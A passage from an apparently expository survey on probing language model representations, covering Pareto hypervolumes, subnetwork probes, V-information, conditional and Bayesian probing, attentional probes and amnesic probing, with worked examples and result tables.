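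Calling a probe simple is ambiguous, because the word can describe either the probe family or the trained probe. A linear probe on Llama's 4,096 coordinates belongs to a high-capacity family, but training with a strong penalty can still produce a matrix with only one large singular value.

### Parts of speech under three measures

The experiments covered Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. For each combination of language, task and representation, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 linear probes with various nuclear-norm penalties and 50 with various rank limits. They also trained 50 networks with zero to five hidden layers, and measured the complexity of these with shuffled labels. The table gives the hypervolumes for part-of-speech labelling, in the order BERT / fastText / one-hot:

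| Language | Nuclear norm | Rank | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85 / 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.78 / 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.70 / 0.57 |
| English | 0.91 / 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.80 / 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.79 / 0.75 / 0.70 |
| Finnish | 0.86 / 0.90 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.78 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.71 / 0.59 |
| Marathi | 0.80 / 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.70 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.57 / 0.45 |
| Turkish | 0.84 / 0.88 / 0.81 | 0.75 / 0.76 / 0.70 | 0.67 / 0.69 / 0.52 |

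Under the nuclear norm, fastText and one-hot vectors together dominate BERT in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. At any limit on the norm, a probe on one of the two is more accurate than the best probe on BERT. One-hot vectors alone do not dominate BERT, because that would require a larger hypervolume than BERT's, and theirs is smaller in all three languages. In English, one-hot vectors do best with very simple probes, and ALBERT with more complex ones.

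These rankings depend heavily on the measure of complexity. In Basque and Finnish, fastText leads under the nuclear norm and BERT leads under rank, although both columns come from linear probes on the same vectors. In Marathi, BERT leads under both matrix measures but is well behind under shuffled labels. Someone who saw only one column could wrongly conclude that one representation generally makes parts of speech easier to extract.

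One-hot vectors also had an advantage that the nuclear norm does not measure. In these experiments, training adjusted a vector for each word along with the probe, while the other representations stayed fixed. The penalty applied only to the probe's matrix, so the word vectors could encode each word's usual label and grow in magnitude to keep the matrix small. With 10,000 words and 300 coordinates per vector, this would add three million trained numbers without increasing the measured complexity.

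Random word vectors are a useful comparison because they identify the word, as one-hot vectors do, but stay fixed during training. Their hypervolumes under the nuclear norm were only 0.57 to 0.63. With shuffled labels, trained word vectors make memorising easier and so raise the measured complexity. On that measure, random vectors did at least as well as one-hot vectors in all five languages. One-hot vectors therefore succeed with simple probes partly because the nuclear norm leaves out the trained word vectors.

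The nuclear norm has no upper limit, so Pimentel and colleagues capped it at 400 to get a finite area. In the invented example, doubling the range of complexity without finding a better probe would raise the hypervolume from 0.71 to (0.71 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.805. As the cap rises, the hypervolume approaches the accuracy of the best probe, which the method was supposed to supplement.

Simple probes were almost as accurate as complex ones on both part-of-speech and arc labelling, so there was little trade-off between accuracy and simplicity to analyse. Across the five languages, even the dictionary lookup scored 72% (Marathi) to 87% (Finnish) on parts of speech and 58% to 68% on arc labels. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that these "toy" tasks are too easy to show how much syntactic information contextual representations make available, and recommend full dependency parsing instead.

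### Dependency parsing

A parser has to find the head of every word, so it can't get far by memorising a label for each one. The researchers simplified an existing parser. Two perceptrons turn each word's vector into one vector for its role as a head and another for its role as a dependent. A matrix W then scores every possible pair:

score(i, j) = headᵢ · W · dependentⱼ.

For each word j, a softmax over all candidates i gives the probability that i is the head of j. The probe omits the LSTM that the original parser used to combine information across the sentence, so information about context has to come from the representation. Accuracy is the share of words assigned the correct head, and the measure of complexity is accuracy on heads shuffled within each sentence.

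The table gives the hypervolumes for parsing, followed by BERT's lead over fastText on parsing and on the two easier tasks, all with shuffled labels as the measure of complexity:

| Language | Random | One-hot | fastText | BERT | Lead, parsing | Lead, arc labels | Lead, parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| English | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
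| Finnish | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Marathi | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.25 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Turkish | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.02 |

In four of the five languages, BERT's lead is largest on parsing. The frontiers are also steeper for parsing, so complex probes have a clear advantage over simple ones. This supports the call for harder tasks, although hypervolumes for different tasks are not strictly comparable.

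Marathi is the exception. Its corpus is tiny, so even a small probe may be able to memorise shuffled heads from BERT's vectors, and would then count as complex. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

More generally, fixed word vectors contain no information about word order. In "the dog chased the cat", both occurrences of "the" have the same fastText vector, so the parser has to give them the same scores, although one belongs to "dog" and the other to "cat". BERT gives the two occurrences different vectors, and would do so even if it had never been trained. Some of BERT's lead may therefore come from position alone. The experiment did not include an untrained copy of BERT, which is needed to measure how much training contributed.

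### Probing with pruned subnetworks

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, did make that comparison. They also proposed tracing accuracy against complexity by removing parts of BERT until what remains performs the task, rather than by adding a perceptron to it.

Each weight, or group of weights, gets a mask that is either 1 (keep) or 0 (remove). Gradient descent can't directly adjust a choice between two values, so during training each mask is a random number from 0 to 1, and gradient descent adjusts its distribution. Training minimizes the task loss plus λ times the expected share of nonzero masks. A small classification head, which is linear for part-of-speech labelling, turns the pruned network's output into labels and is trained along with the masks. The remaining weights keep their original values.

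Cao and colleagues compared this method with a perceptron that has one hidden layer, on parts of speech, dependency parsing and named entities (the names of people, places and organisations). They tested each probe on trained BERT, on a copy with a random encoder but trained word embeddings, and on a copy that was random throughout. The scores, in percent and in that order, were:

| Task | Subnetwork | Perceptron |
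|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 / 87.5 / 71.5 | 90.3 / 86.5 / 69.2 |
| Dependency parsing | 86.9 / 54.3 / 39.8 | 76.7 / 54.1 / 42.8 |
| Named entities | 87.9 / 68.1 / 30.8 | 84.8 / 69.4 / 53.3 |

With the perceptron as the probe, training the encoder adds less than 4 points on part-of-speech tagging but almost 23 on parsing. So position and a random mixture of neighbouring words don't account for BERT's advantage in parsing, and harder tasks show more of what the encoder gained from training.

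Cao and colleagues describe their subnetwork probe as better than a perceptron at finding properties in a trained model and worse at learning them by itself. The first claim fits the results on all three tasks. The second holds for named entities, and for parsing when the whole model is random. On parts of speech, the subnetwork probe scores higher than the perceptron on both random models, so part of its advantage on that task could come from learning the task.

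To draw the curve, they varied how many weights share a mask and counted one bit per mask. With one mask for each of 72 weight matrices, the probe uses 72 bits, and it reached high accuracy on parts of speech and parsing. Even at only one bit per weight, the perceptron's accuracy dropped sharply at around 20,000 bits, so by this count the subnetwork probe dominates it.

The count leaves out the classification head. For the 17 universal part-of-speech tags, a linear head on BERT's 768 coordinates has 13,073 parameters, far more than the 72 bits of the mask. Both probes use such a head, so including it would not change their order. But a probe consisting of the head alone would count as zero bits. It could read all 768 coordinates of the intact model, whereas the smallest perceptron first reduces them to one number. Without a result for the head alone, it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy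 at 72 bits comes from the masks.

A fine-grained mask is also a complex probe. One mask per weight takes about 42 million bits, and Cao and colleagues cite earlier work that used masks to teach an image classifier entirely new tasks. Pruning also changes the computation, so the method shows what parts of the network can do when the rest is switched off, not what is accessible from a particular vector in the intact model.

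In return, the method shows where in the network the useful weights are. In trained BERT, the weights that remained for parts of speech were in the lowest layers, those for dependencies were higher, and those for named entities were higher still. With the random encoder, they were spread evenly across the layers. Researchers were still using the method in 2025, for example in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*.

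### Curves for newer language models

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, measured accuracy against probe size in several current models. Their linear probes detect whether a short text involves a concept such as ambition, using the vector of the last token. Rank is no help here, because a linear probe for a yes-or-no label uses only one direction and always has rank 1. They instead reduced each vector to its principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most, and gave the probe one weight per component. The accuracies for ambition, in percent, were:

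| Model and layer | 20 weights | 40 weights | 80 weights | All coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, layer 1 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 81 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 15 | 74 | 78 | 80 | 91 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 32 | 73 | 84 | 88 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, layer 1 | 65 | 67 | 74 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, layer 15 | 76 | 78 | 82 | 89 |

The curves for Llama's layers 1 and 15 cross. Layer 15 is ahead with 20 or 40 weights, behind with 80, and far ahead with all 4,096. A hypervolume would hide the crossing and could mislead. Calculated from these four points as in the invented example, the hypervolume is 0.81 for layer 1 and 0.80 for layer 15. The probe with 91% accuracy adds no area because it lies at the maximum complexity. If we join the points with straight lines instead, layer 15 is ahead, with about 0.85 against 0.81 for layer 1. Pimentel and colleagues advise against reporting hypervolumes without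 the curves.

More complexity can also lower accuracy. In the first layer of Qwen, the probe that uses all 896 coordinates is 5 points less accurate than the one that uses 80, probably because it overfits. A Pareto frontier excludes such a probe, since a simpler one is more accurate.

Abdelwahab and colleagues take the good results of small probes as evidence that the models, not the probes, had learned the concepts. In a weaker check, they trained probes on random labels and tested them on the real ones, and accuracy fell to about 50%. But a probe trained on random labels can't predict real ones even if it has memorised every training example, so this test would give the same result for a probe of any capacity. Measuring accuracy on the training text, as *Pareto Probing* does, would have revealed memorisation.

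Their concepts may also be too easy, like part-of-speech labelling. A probe on the average of Llama's word embeddings, before any layer had processed the text, detected ambition with 87% accuracy. Much of the label must therefore be predictable from which words occur in the text.

Other recent studies compare linear with nonlinear probes without tracing a whole curve of accuracy against complexity. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), which studies failures on medical questions, found perceptrons no better than linear probes at classification, and another nonlinear classifier only slightly better at predicting correctness, with an AUROC of 0.734 against 0.720. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), nonlinear probes were more accurate but led to the same conclusions about which model and which layers did best.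 With the small samples typical of bias audits, more complex probes can detect bias less reliably. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports that linear probes detected bias in 69 of 72 cases, perceptrons in 53 and another nonlinear classifier in 46.

A linear probe may not be enough when the label depends on a combination of features. Lee and Kondor propose measuring complexity by polynomial degree. They prove that the only families of limited size that treat affinely related vectors alike are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes have degree 1. A degree-2 probe can multiply two linear scores, which solves the earlier singular and plural example because (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) is positive if the two coordinates are equal and negative if they differ.

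A full degree-2 polynomial in 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million coefficients, but a single product of two linear scores, plus a linear part, has only about 12,300. On a task about agreement between tokens, adding one such product raised AUROC by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points over linear probes across Pythia models of different sizes. A frontier drawn only from linear probes would not have shown this gain, however many ranks and penalties it covered.

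## Information relative to a limited reader

Control tasks, description length and Pareto frontiers all add a second measurement to a probe's accuracy or cross-entropy. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) instead changed the definition of information in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They count only the information that a reader can extract with a fixed set of functions, so an encrypted document and its plain text are no longer equally informative.

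### Entropy for a probe family

Let V be a probe family, for example all linear probes. Each probe q in V gives the label t a probability q(t | r) when it receives the vector r, and a probability q(t | ∅) when it receives nothing. Xu and colleagues define the V-entropy of the label, with and without the representation, as the lowest cross-entropy in the family:

H_V(T) = inf over q in V of the average of −log₂ q(t | ∅)

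H_V(T | R) = inf over q in V of the average of −log₂ q(t | r).

Here "inf" means the lowest value that probes in V can reach or come arbitrarily close to. The V-information is the difference:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

It is the number of bits by which the representation improves the best prediction that the family allows.

The definition requires V to meet one condition, called optional ignorance by Xu and colleagues. If a probe in V can give a set of probabilities for one input, V must also contain a probe that gives those same probabilities for every input and when there is no input. Linear probes meet this condition because setting the matrix W to zero leaves only the constant b. A reader can therefore always ignore the representation, so V-information is never negative.

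Mutual information is the special case in which V contains every function from vectors to probabilities. A probe's cross-entropy is H(T | R) plus a penalty for differing from the true distribution. An unrestricted V includes the true distribution, so the penalty can be zero. H_V(T | R) then equals H(T | R), H_V(T) equals H(T), and H_V(T) − H_V(T | R) equals I(T; R). The equality between sentence and representation therefore holds for this family but may not hold for smaller ones.

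A linear probe can match the label frequencies with b alone, so for linear probes H_V(T) is also H(T). The V-information is then H(T) minus the lowest cross-entropy that any linear probe achieves. Researchers who train a linear probe and report its cross-entropy are already estimating this quantity. In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues treated such estimates as lower bounds on the mutual information, and poor ones if the probe was weak. Estimating V-information this way requires enough data and adequate training, but not a stronger probe.

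### Two bits and their exclusive or

Suppose a and b are independent random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label T is a XOR b, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal, as in the earlier singular and plural example. One representation is the pair (a, b), and another is the single bit a XOR b. Both determine the label, so both have 1 bit of mutual information with it.

A linear logistic probe on the pair computes a score z = w₁a + w₂b + c and gives the label 1 a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Its scores for the four possible inputs are:

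| a | b | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | c |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + c |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + c |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + c |

A good probe would have negative scores in the first two rows and positive scores in the last two. But the first two scores always have the same sum as the last two, so this is impossible.

The same fact gives the probe's lowest cross-entropy. Its surprisal on an input is log₂(1 + e^u), where u is z if the label is 0 and −z if the label is 1. The four values of u add up to zero. The surprisal is convex in u, so its average over the four inputs is at least its value at the average u, which is log₂(1 + e⁰) = 1 bit. The probe reaches 1 bit only if every score is zero, which means it predicts 50–50 on every input. The best linear probe on (a, b) thus extracts 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

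A probe on the single bit x = a XOR b can use the score w(x − ½). With w = 10, it gives the right label a probability of 0.993 and has a cross-entropy of about 0.01 bits. With w = 20, the cross-entropy is about 0.00007 bits. As w grows, the cross-entropy gets arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it, so the V-information is 1 bit.

Computing a XOR b from the pair therefore leaves the mutual information unchanged but raises the V-information from 0 to 1 bit. The data-processing inequality does not hold for V-information, because the processing can include computations that the reader could not have done. A neural network layer can do such computations for a linear probe, as the layers of Alain and Bengio's image classifiers did.

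Xu and colleagues use decryption as their example. Let X be a text encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher, and let V be a set of functions for processing ordinary language. The V-information from X to the text's topic is close to zero, but decrypting X raises it. This example relies on the unproven assumption that RSA is hard to break, which the two-bit example does not need.

Unlike mutual information, V-information also depends on direction, which is why its symbol contains an arrow. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from their product. For a reader restricted to fast computations, the primes therefore provide much more V-information about the product than the product provides about the primes.

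*Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) tracks V-information through the layers of several models, including the Llama series, to measure how much the hidden states reveal about an answer given in the context. It plots only −H_V(T | R), which is enough for comparing layers because H_V(T) does not depend on the layer. Such a curve can rise or fall even if every layer keeps the whole text.

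Xu and colleagues also proved that V-information can be estimated from samples, with an error bound that depends on the complexity of V. The bound can be loose. For one family of linear regressions, where input and label vectors have length at most 1, 10,000 examples guarantee an error below about 0.3 nats with 90% probability, but the V-information itself cannot exceed 0.5 nats. Four times as many examples would halve the bound.

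### What a layer adds to a baseline

Hewitt and Liang had suspected that probes do well on ELMo's first layer partly because words are easy to identify from it. To separate what a layer adds from what the word already reveals, Hewitt and colleagues extended V-information to two inputs. If B is a baseline, such as a fixed word vector, the conditional V-information is

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R).

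In conditional probing, researchers train one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline concatenated with the representation. They subtract the second probe's cross-entropy from the first's. The usual method, which Hewitt and colleagues call baselined probing, gives the second probe only the representation.

Baselined and conditional probing can give very different results. Suppose 40% of the words in a text are always nouns, 40% are always verbs, and the remaining 20% are occurrences of "love", which is a noun half the time. A representation marks each occurrence of "love" as a noun or a verb and is blank for all other words. The noun-or-verb label has 1 bit of entropy. Knowing the word leaves 0.2 bits of uncertainty and knowing the representation leaves 0.8, so baselined probing gives 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 bits. Knowing both leaves no uncertainty, so conditional probing gives 0.2 bits,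 which is the information the representation adds to the word.

For an unrestricted reader and a representation that identifies the word, the two results would both equal the gain that Pimentel and colleagues estimated. They differ when a probe cannot recover the word from the representation, which is how the negative gains for BERT in Turkish and other languages arose. Conditional probing gives the probe the word's vector directly, so with perfect training its result cannot be negative.

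Hewitt and colleagues applied linear probes to the two contextual layers of ELMo, with its word vectors as the baseline. The results, in bits, were:

| Task | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
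| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For parts of speech, the first layer's lead shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 bits once both probes receive the word vector, so about half of the apparent difference between the layers is information that the word vector already supplies. In RoBERTa, which has twelve contextual layers, baselined probing suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part available from the word vectors fades, while the part that comes from context remains accessible much deeper in the network. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning on the word vectors did not change the pattern across RoBERTa's layers.

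The sentiment row shows how precise these estimates are. A probe that receives both vectors can ignore the baseline, so the conditional value can't be lower than the baselined one. But for layer 1, the conditional estimate is 0.17 and the baselined estimate is 0.18. Training, sampling or rounding must have introduced an error of at least 0.01 bits, which is half the remaining gap between the layers for parts of speech.

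Conditional probing also depends on V because the reader has to combine the representation with the baseline. Suppose one word is a noun in 75% of its uses and an equally common word is a verb in 75% of its uses. The representation is a single bit that is 1 when the current use is the less common one. The word and the bit together determine the part of speech, so for an unrestricted reader the bit adds all 0.81 bits of information missing from the word. But a 1 means "verb" for the first word and "noun" for the second. A linear probe can only add the evidence from the two inputs, so its best weight for the bit is zero and the conditional V-information for linear probes is 0 bits.

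*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the same kind of conditional quantity to compare representations with each other.

### A reader with a prior and limited data

V-information assumes that the reader has found the best probe in V, however much data this takes. Two representations that differ only in how many examples a probe needs have the same V-information. The Bayesian mutual information of Pimentel and Cotterell depends on the reader's prior over probes and on the N labelled examples the reader has seen. It equals the reader's cross-entropy without the representation minus the reader's cross-entropy with the representation.

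The reader's predictions come from its prior and the N examples, but the average is over real text, so confident mistakes count against it.

Take a label and a representation of one bit each. The label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the reader knows this. In reality the two bits agree 90% of the time, which gives a mutual information of 0.53 bits. The reader considers two hypotheses, that they agree 90% of the time and that they disagree 90% of the time. Its Bayesian mutual information depends on where it starts and what it has seen:

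| Reader | Information extracted |
|---|---|
| Undecided, no examples | 0 bits |
| Undecided, then one example where the bits agree | 0.49 bits |
| Undecided, then one example where they disagree | −1.26 bits |
| 90% sure from the start that they usually agree, no examples | 0.49 bits |
| Any of these after very many examples | 0.53 bits |

In this case, a favourable prior helps the reader exactly as much as one typical example. An unlucky example makes the representation harmful to the reader for a while, because the reader then favours the wrong rule.

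With unlimited data, Bayesian mutual information approaches V-information, the end of the reader's learning curve. This limit is finite, whereas the codelength of the labels grows without limit as Alice sends more of them. Surplus description length, measured against the true entropy, can also grow indefinitely. Pimentel and Cotterell show that this surplus equals the information the labels provide about the probe's weights. If the weights are continuous, more data can always specify them more precisely.

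In the probing experiment, the reader was a network with zero to two hidden layers and a Gaussian prior over its weights. When it had seen very few examples, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT gave it negative information about English dependency arcs, but fastText did not. With plenty of English data, ALBERT made the most information available. By the end of the corpus, the curves of information against number of examples had almost levelled off for part-of-speech labelling in English, Basque and Turkish, but were still rising for dependency arcs.

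Pimentel and Cotterell see these curves as an answer to *Pareto Probing*, which had dismissed part-of-speech labelling as too easy. The task becomes hard again when the reader has few examples to learn from. This answer holds for comparisons with little data, but it doesn't show that the task reveals much about syntax.

The reader in the experiment is only approximately Bayesian. The definition averages predictions over all plausible settings of the weights, but the experiment used only the most probable setting. With few examples, many settings fit about equally well, and averaging over them would make the predictions less confident. Some of the negative information may therefore come from this approximation rather than from the representations.

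### Counting the work of finding the rule

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) criticises V-entropy for limiting the time a reader needs to use a function but not the time it needs to find one. It also objects that V-entropy measures only what remains unpredictable. V-entropy is zero whenever a function in the reader's family predicts a label perfectly, whether that function is simple or very complex. So real parts of speech and Hewitt and Liang's random word labels might look almost equally easy for a large perceptron with unlimited data.

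Their alternative produces two numbers. Applied to probing, it considers every program P that predicts the labels from the representations within a time limit, and picks the one that minimises

length of P in bits + expected bits for the labels, given P and R.

The first term is the *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that a reader with this much time can extract. The second is the time-bounded entropy, what still looks random to that reader. Together they form the two-part code from description-length probing, with an added limit on computation that covers both training and use.

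A pseudorandom generator shows why the reader's limit matters. It might stretch a secret key of 256 random bits into a million bits. The output has a Shannon entropy of only 256 bits, because the key determines all of it. If the generator is secure, a reader who has neither the key nor an impractical amount of computing time can hardly predict any of the output, so its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. Its epiplexity is tiny, because it has no pattern that the reader could learn.

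In practice, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity roughly as the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. For a probe, this area is the remainder that Voita and Titov got from the online code. Finzi and colleagues want to choose training data, so they look for high epiplexity because a network learns more reusable structure from such data. But in probing, a low value would be good because it would mean that little remains for the probe to learn. Epiplexity still depends on the reader's time limit, just as V-information depends on V.

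### The choice of probe returns as the choice of reader

Under all these definitions, the answer depends on the reader, and the choice of reader can decide which of two representations looks better. In the XOR example, suppose one representation is the pair (a, b) and the other is a copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time. A linear probe extracts 0 bits from the pair and 0.53 bits from the copy. A probe that can also use the product ab can compute the label exactly as a + b − 2ab, so it extracts 1 bit from the pair and still 0.53 bits from the copy. This reverses the ranking, and neither ranking is more correct unless we specify which reader matters.

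The choice of V revives the old disagreement over simple and complex probes. Hewitt and Liang would choose a small V, while Pimentel and colleagues (2020) would choose the largest. V-information doesn't settle which of them is right, but researchers who use it must state their choice because the family is part of the notation.

Hewitt and colleagues accept this dependence and treat V as a hypothesis about the form in which a model encodes a property. A linear family expresses the hypothesis that the property lies along directions in the vector space. Hewitt and Manning's 2019 proposal that distances between vectors encode syntax trees requires a different family. On this view, getting 0 bits from (a, b) is a valid result because it refutes the linear hypothesis. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky likewise argue in *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) that a study's stated goal should determine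 how expressive its probe is.

These replies are reasonable for questions about how vectors are arranged. They help less with questions about what information is accessible to the language model itself, because a researcher can propose many probe families that have nothing to do with how the model works.

The dependence on V is an advantage when the reader is known, because the same text can hold different amounts of usable information for different readers. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) studied product listings on the online marketplace Etsy with a language model as the reader. They had GPT-5-mini make decisions about the listings, such as whether to select or pass over one. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict these decisions with and without the listing, using separate models for listings from before and after the release of ChatGPT. The usable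 information in the listings rose by 0.143 bits between the two periods, over 40% of the largest possible increase. In a study with people as the readers, Frey and Ethayarajh found little or no change.

They also used pointwise V-information, a version of the measure for single examples. It is the logarithm of the factor by which the input changes the probability a reader gives the right answer. If the right answer is "noun" and the reader gives it a probability of 0.5 without a vector and 0.9 with it, the vector provides log₂(0.9 / 0.5), about 0.85 bits. If the probability instead falls to 0.25, the vector provides −1 bit. V-information is the average of these values over all examples. Frey and Ethayarajh acknowledge that with a reader as large as Llama, nobody can guarantee that training found the best function in the family, so the values partly depend on how the training went.

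### A probe that copies part of the model

The reader can be based on the language model's own architecture when a claim is about what the model could do with its own representations. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a probe should have exactly the same form as the component that reads the representation. V is then the set of functions that component could compute with different weights.

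This reply is better than the others because it bases the choice of probe on what the network itself computes, instead of leaving it to the researcher. For example, a language model's last layer multiplies a vector by a matrix and applies a softmax, so a linear probe is the right one for the vectors that enter that layer. At earlier layers, the vectors are read by attention heads and MLPs, which can compute different functions.

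Pimentel and colleagues tested attention heads, since these are the only components of a transformer that combine vectors from several words. For the words at positions i and j, a head computes the score

α_ij = (K rᵢ) · (Q rⱼ),

where the matrices K and Q each reduce a vector to a shorter one, of 64 numbers in these models. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which determine how much each word's vector contributes to the next layer's vectors. The attentional probe has the same form, but the researchers train new matrices K and Q for it. For BERT's 768 coordinates this means 98,304 weights.

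The task is to predict a sentence's whole dependency tree, but not the labels on its arcs. To get a probability for a tree, the researchers multiply the attention weights of all its arcs and divide by the sum of these products over all possible trees. If a sentence had only two possible trees, with products of 0.3 and 0.1, the first would get a probability of 0.75. A 15-word sentence, the average length in the English corpus, has 15¹⁴ (about 3 × 10¹⁶) possible trees, but the sum can be computed with a theorem about determinants, without listing every tree.

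They compared the results with an estimate of the mutual information from a stronger parser with extra hidden layers. By the equality theorem this should be the same for every contextual representation, so they used the highest estimate for each language. In English it was 31.2 bits per sentence:

| Model | Best layer | Attentional probe | Share of 31.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 bits | 90% |
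| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 bits | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 bits | 82% |

A single attention head could therefore extract most of the syntactic information from a middle layer. The results were similar for multilingual BERT in Basque, Tamil and Turkish. The probe could not recover most of the tree from an untrained transformer with BERT's architecture, so the measure, unlike mutual information, can detect an effect of training.

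The researchers also tried a more restricted probe in which K and Q are the same matrix, as in some earlier work on syntax trees, so the score for i and j always equals the score for j and i. In English this probe extracted at most 23 bits, so a probe less flexible than the model's own heads would have underestimated what those heads could extract.

The shares in the table make recovery look more complete than it is. If both probes start from the same uncertainty, a shortfall of 3.2 bits means that the attentional probe typically gives the correct tree about one-ninth the probability that the stronger parser does.

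The starting uncertainty, H_V(T), is hard to estimate because nobody can count how often each whole tree occurs. The researchers therefore estimated it by training probes that received only the positions of the words. An attention head may predict trees poorly from positions alone, which would make the estimates of both H_V(T) and the V-information too high.

Pimentel and colleagues state that V-information never exceeds mutual information, but this is only certain if the reader can match the true label frequencies without the representation. Suppose a reader can only assign each label value a probability of 0.01 or 0.99. If the label has two equally likely values, the reader's cross-entropy is about 3.33 bits without the representation and about 0.01 bits with a representation that reveals the label. The V-information is then about 3.3 bits, although the label has only 1 bit of entropy.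 The shares of 82% to 90% could therefore be somewhat too high.

### Which component, and with which weights

The principle does not determine which component to copy. The vectors that leave BERT's seventh layer go to several attention heads in the eighth, and their effects then pass through all the later layers. One head may be too weak to compute something that a head and an MLP could compute together, just as a linear probe is too weak to compute a XOR b. If a probe that copies one component fails, this shows only that the component could not extract the property by itself.

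Copying the whole remainder of the network would avoid this problem but would bring back the original one, because such a reader might extract almost anything. Pimentel and colleagues give a further reason to keep the component small. They split a probe's measured loss into four parts:

loss = H(T | R) + loss from the limits of V + loss from imperfect training + sampling error.

V-information is meant to capture the second part. If V resembled all of BERT, this part would be small and the third would probably be much larger, so the result would mostly reflect how well the probe had trained. For a single attention head, they expect training to find a nearly optimal probe.

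Researchers also choose the formula that turns a head's attention weights into tree probabilities, since attention heads do not produce trees directly. A head could use syntax in a form that this formula does not capture.

The logit lens, a method from 2020, also takes its weights from the model. It applies the model's trained output layer to vectors from earlier layers and shows which next words the output layer would predict from them. *Mechanistic?* (2024), which traces the history of interpretability research, groups it with the attentional probe because both follow the model's own processing. The logit lens involves no training, so it can't learn the task from labels, but it can read only what the output layer already expresses.

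*What do your logits know?* (2026) investigates how much of the information in a model's hidden states survives the step to logits, the scores for each possible next token. Answering this also requires a limited reader, or a limit on how many scores the reader sees. Llama-3.1-8B turns 4,096 coordinates into about 128,000 scores, and unless its output matrix is degenerate, one could in principle calculate the coordinates from the scores, so no mutual information would be lost.

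Giving a probe the same form as a model component does not show what the component's weights do, because V-information describes the best reader in a family and the component may be a bad one. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) compares two systems whose inputs each have 1 bit of V-information for the same family. One system classifies every case correctly, and the other is wrong half the time.

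This gap also matters for philosophical accounts of representation. For an internal state to represent something, *Representation in large language models* (2025) requires that the state carry information about it and that the language model be able to exploit that information. The paper suggests that probes can test both conditions. However, an ordinary probe tests only whether the probe itself can exploit the information. The attentional probe comes closer to testing whether the model can, because an attention head with suitable weights could do what the probe does.

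Pimentel and colleagues therefore distinguish the information a component could extract from the information it does extract. They claim to measure only the first, which is an upper limit on the second. They also tested BERT's own attention heads by putting the heads' trained weights into the formula for trees. None of the heads produced weights that closely resembled a syntax tree, and each was far less accurate than the attentional probe. BERT may spread the syntactic information over several heads, each handling a few kinds of arc, or it may compute its attention weights without using most of that information.

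## Whether causal tests escape the problem

To find out which information a model uses, and not just which it could extract, researchers have to change its vectors and observe its output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) thought that probing results could not support conclusions about a model's behaviour, so in *Amnesic Probing* they removed properties from BERT's vectors and measured the effect on its predictions. If BERT predicts words just as well without part-of-speech information, it was probably not relying on it. They found no correlation between how well a probe could decode a property and how much that property mattered for BERT's predictions.

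Projection is a simple way to remove a property. If a linear probe distinguishes singular from plural using a single direction, setting every vector's component along that direction to zero stops the probe from telling them apart. But the vectors may still contain the information, because losing one of BERT's 768 dimensions need not make any two sentences' vectors identical, and an unrestricted probe could then still recover the sentence. Projection removes only what a linear probe can extract, and the model's later layers are nonlinear, so the model may still use the property even if its output doesn't change. A changed output can also mislead if the removed direction carried other information.

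In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy changed the model's task instead of its vectors. Their probes decoded a property such as tense about equally well whether or not the task required it, even with word embeddings trained from scratch. One would expect this if a model keeps its input.

### Swapping values between two runs

Removing a property shows at most whether it matters. Causal abstraction tests the more detailed claim that a network implements a particular algorithm. Roughly, the network implements the algorithm if swapping its internal values changes its output in the same way as the corresponding swap would change the algorithm's output.

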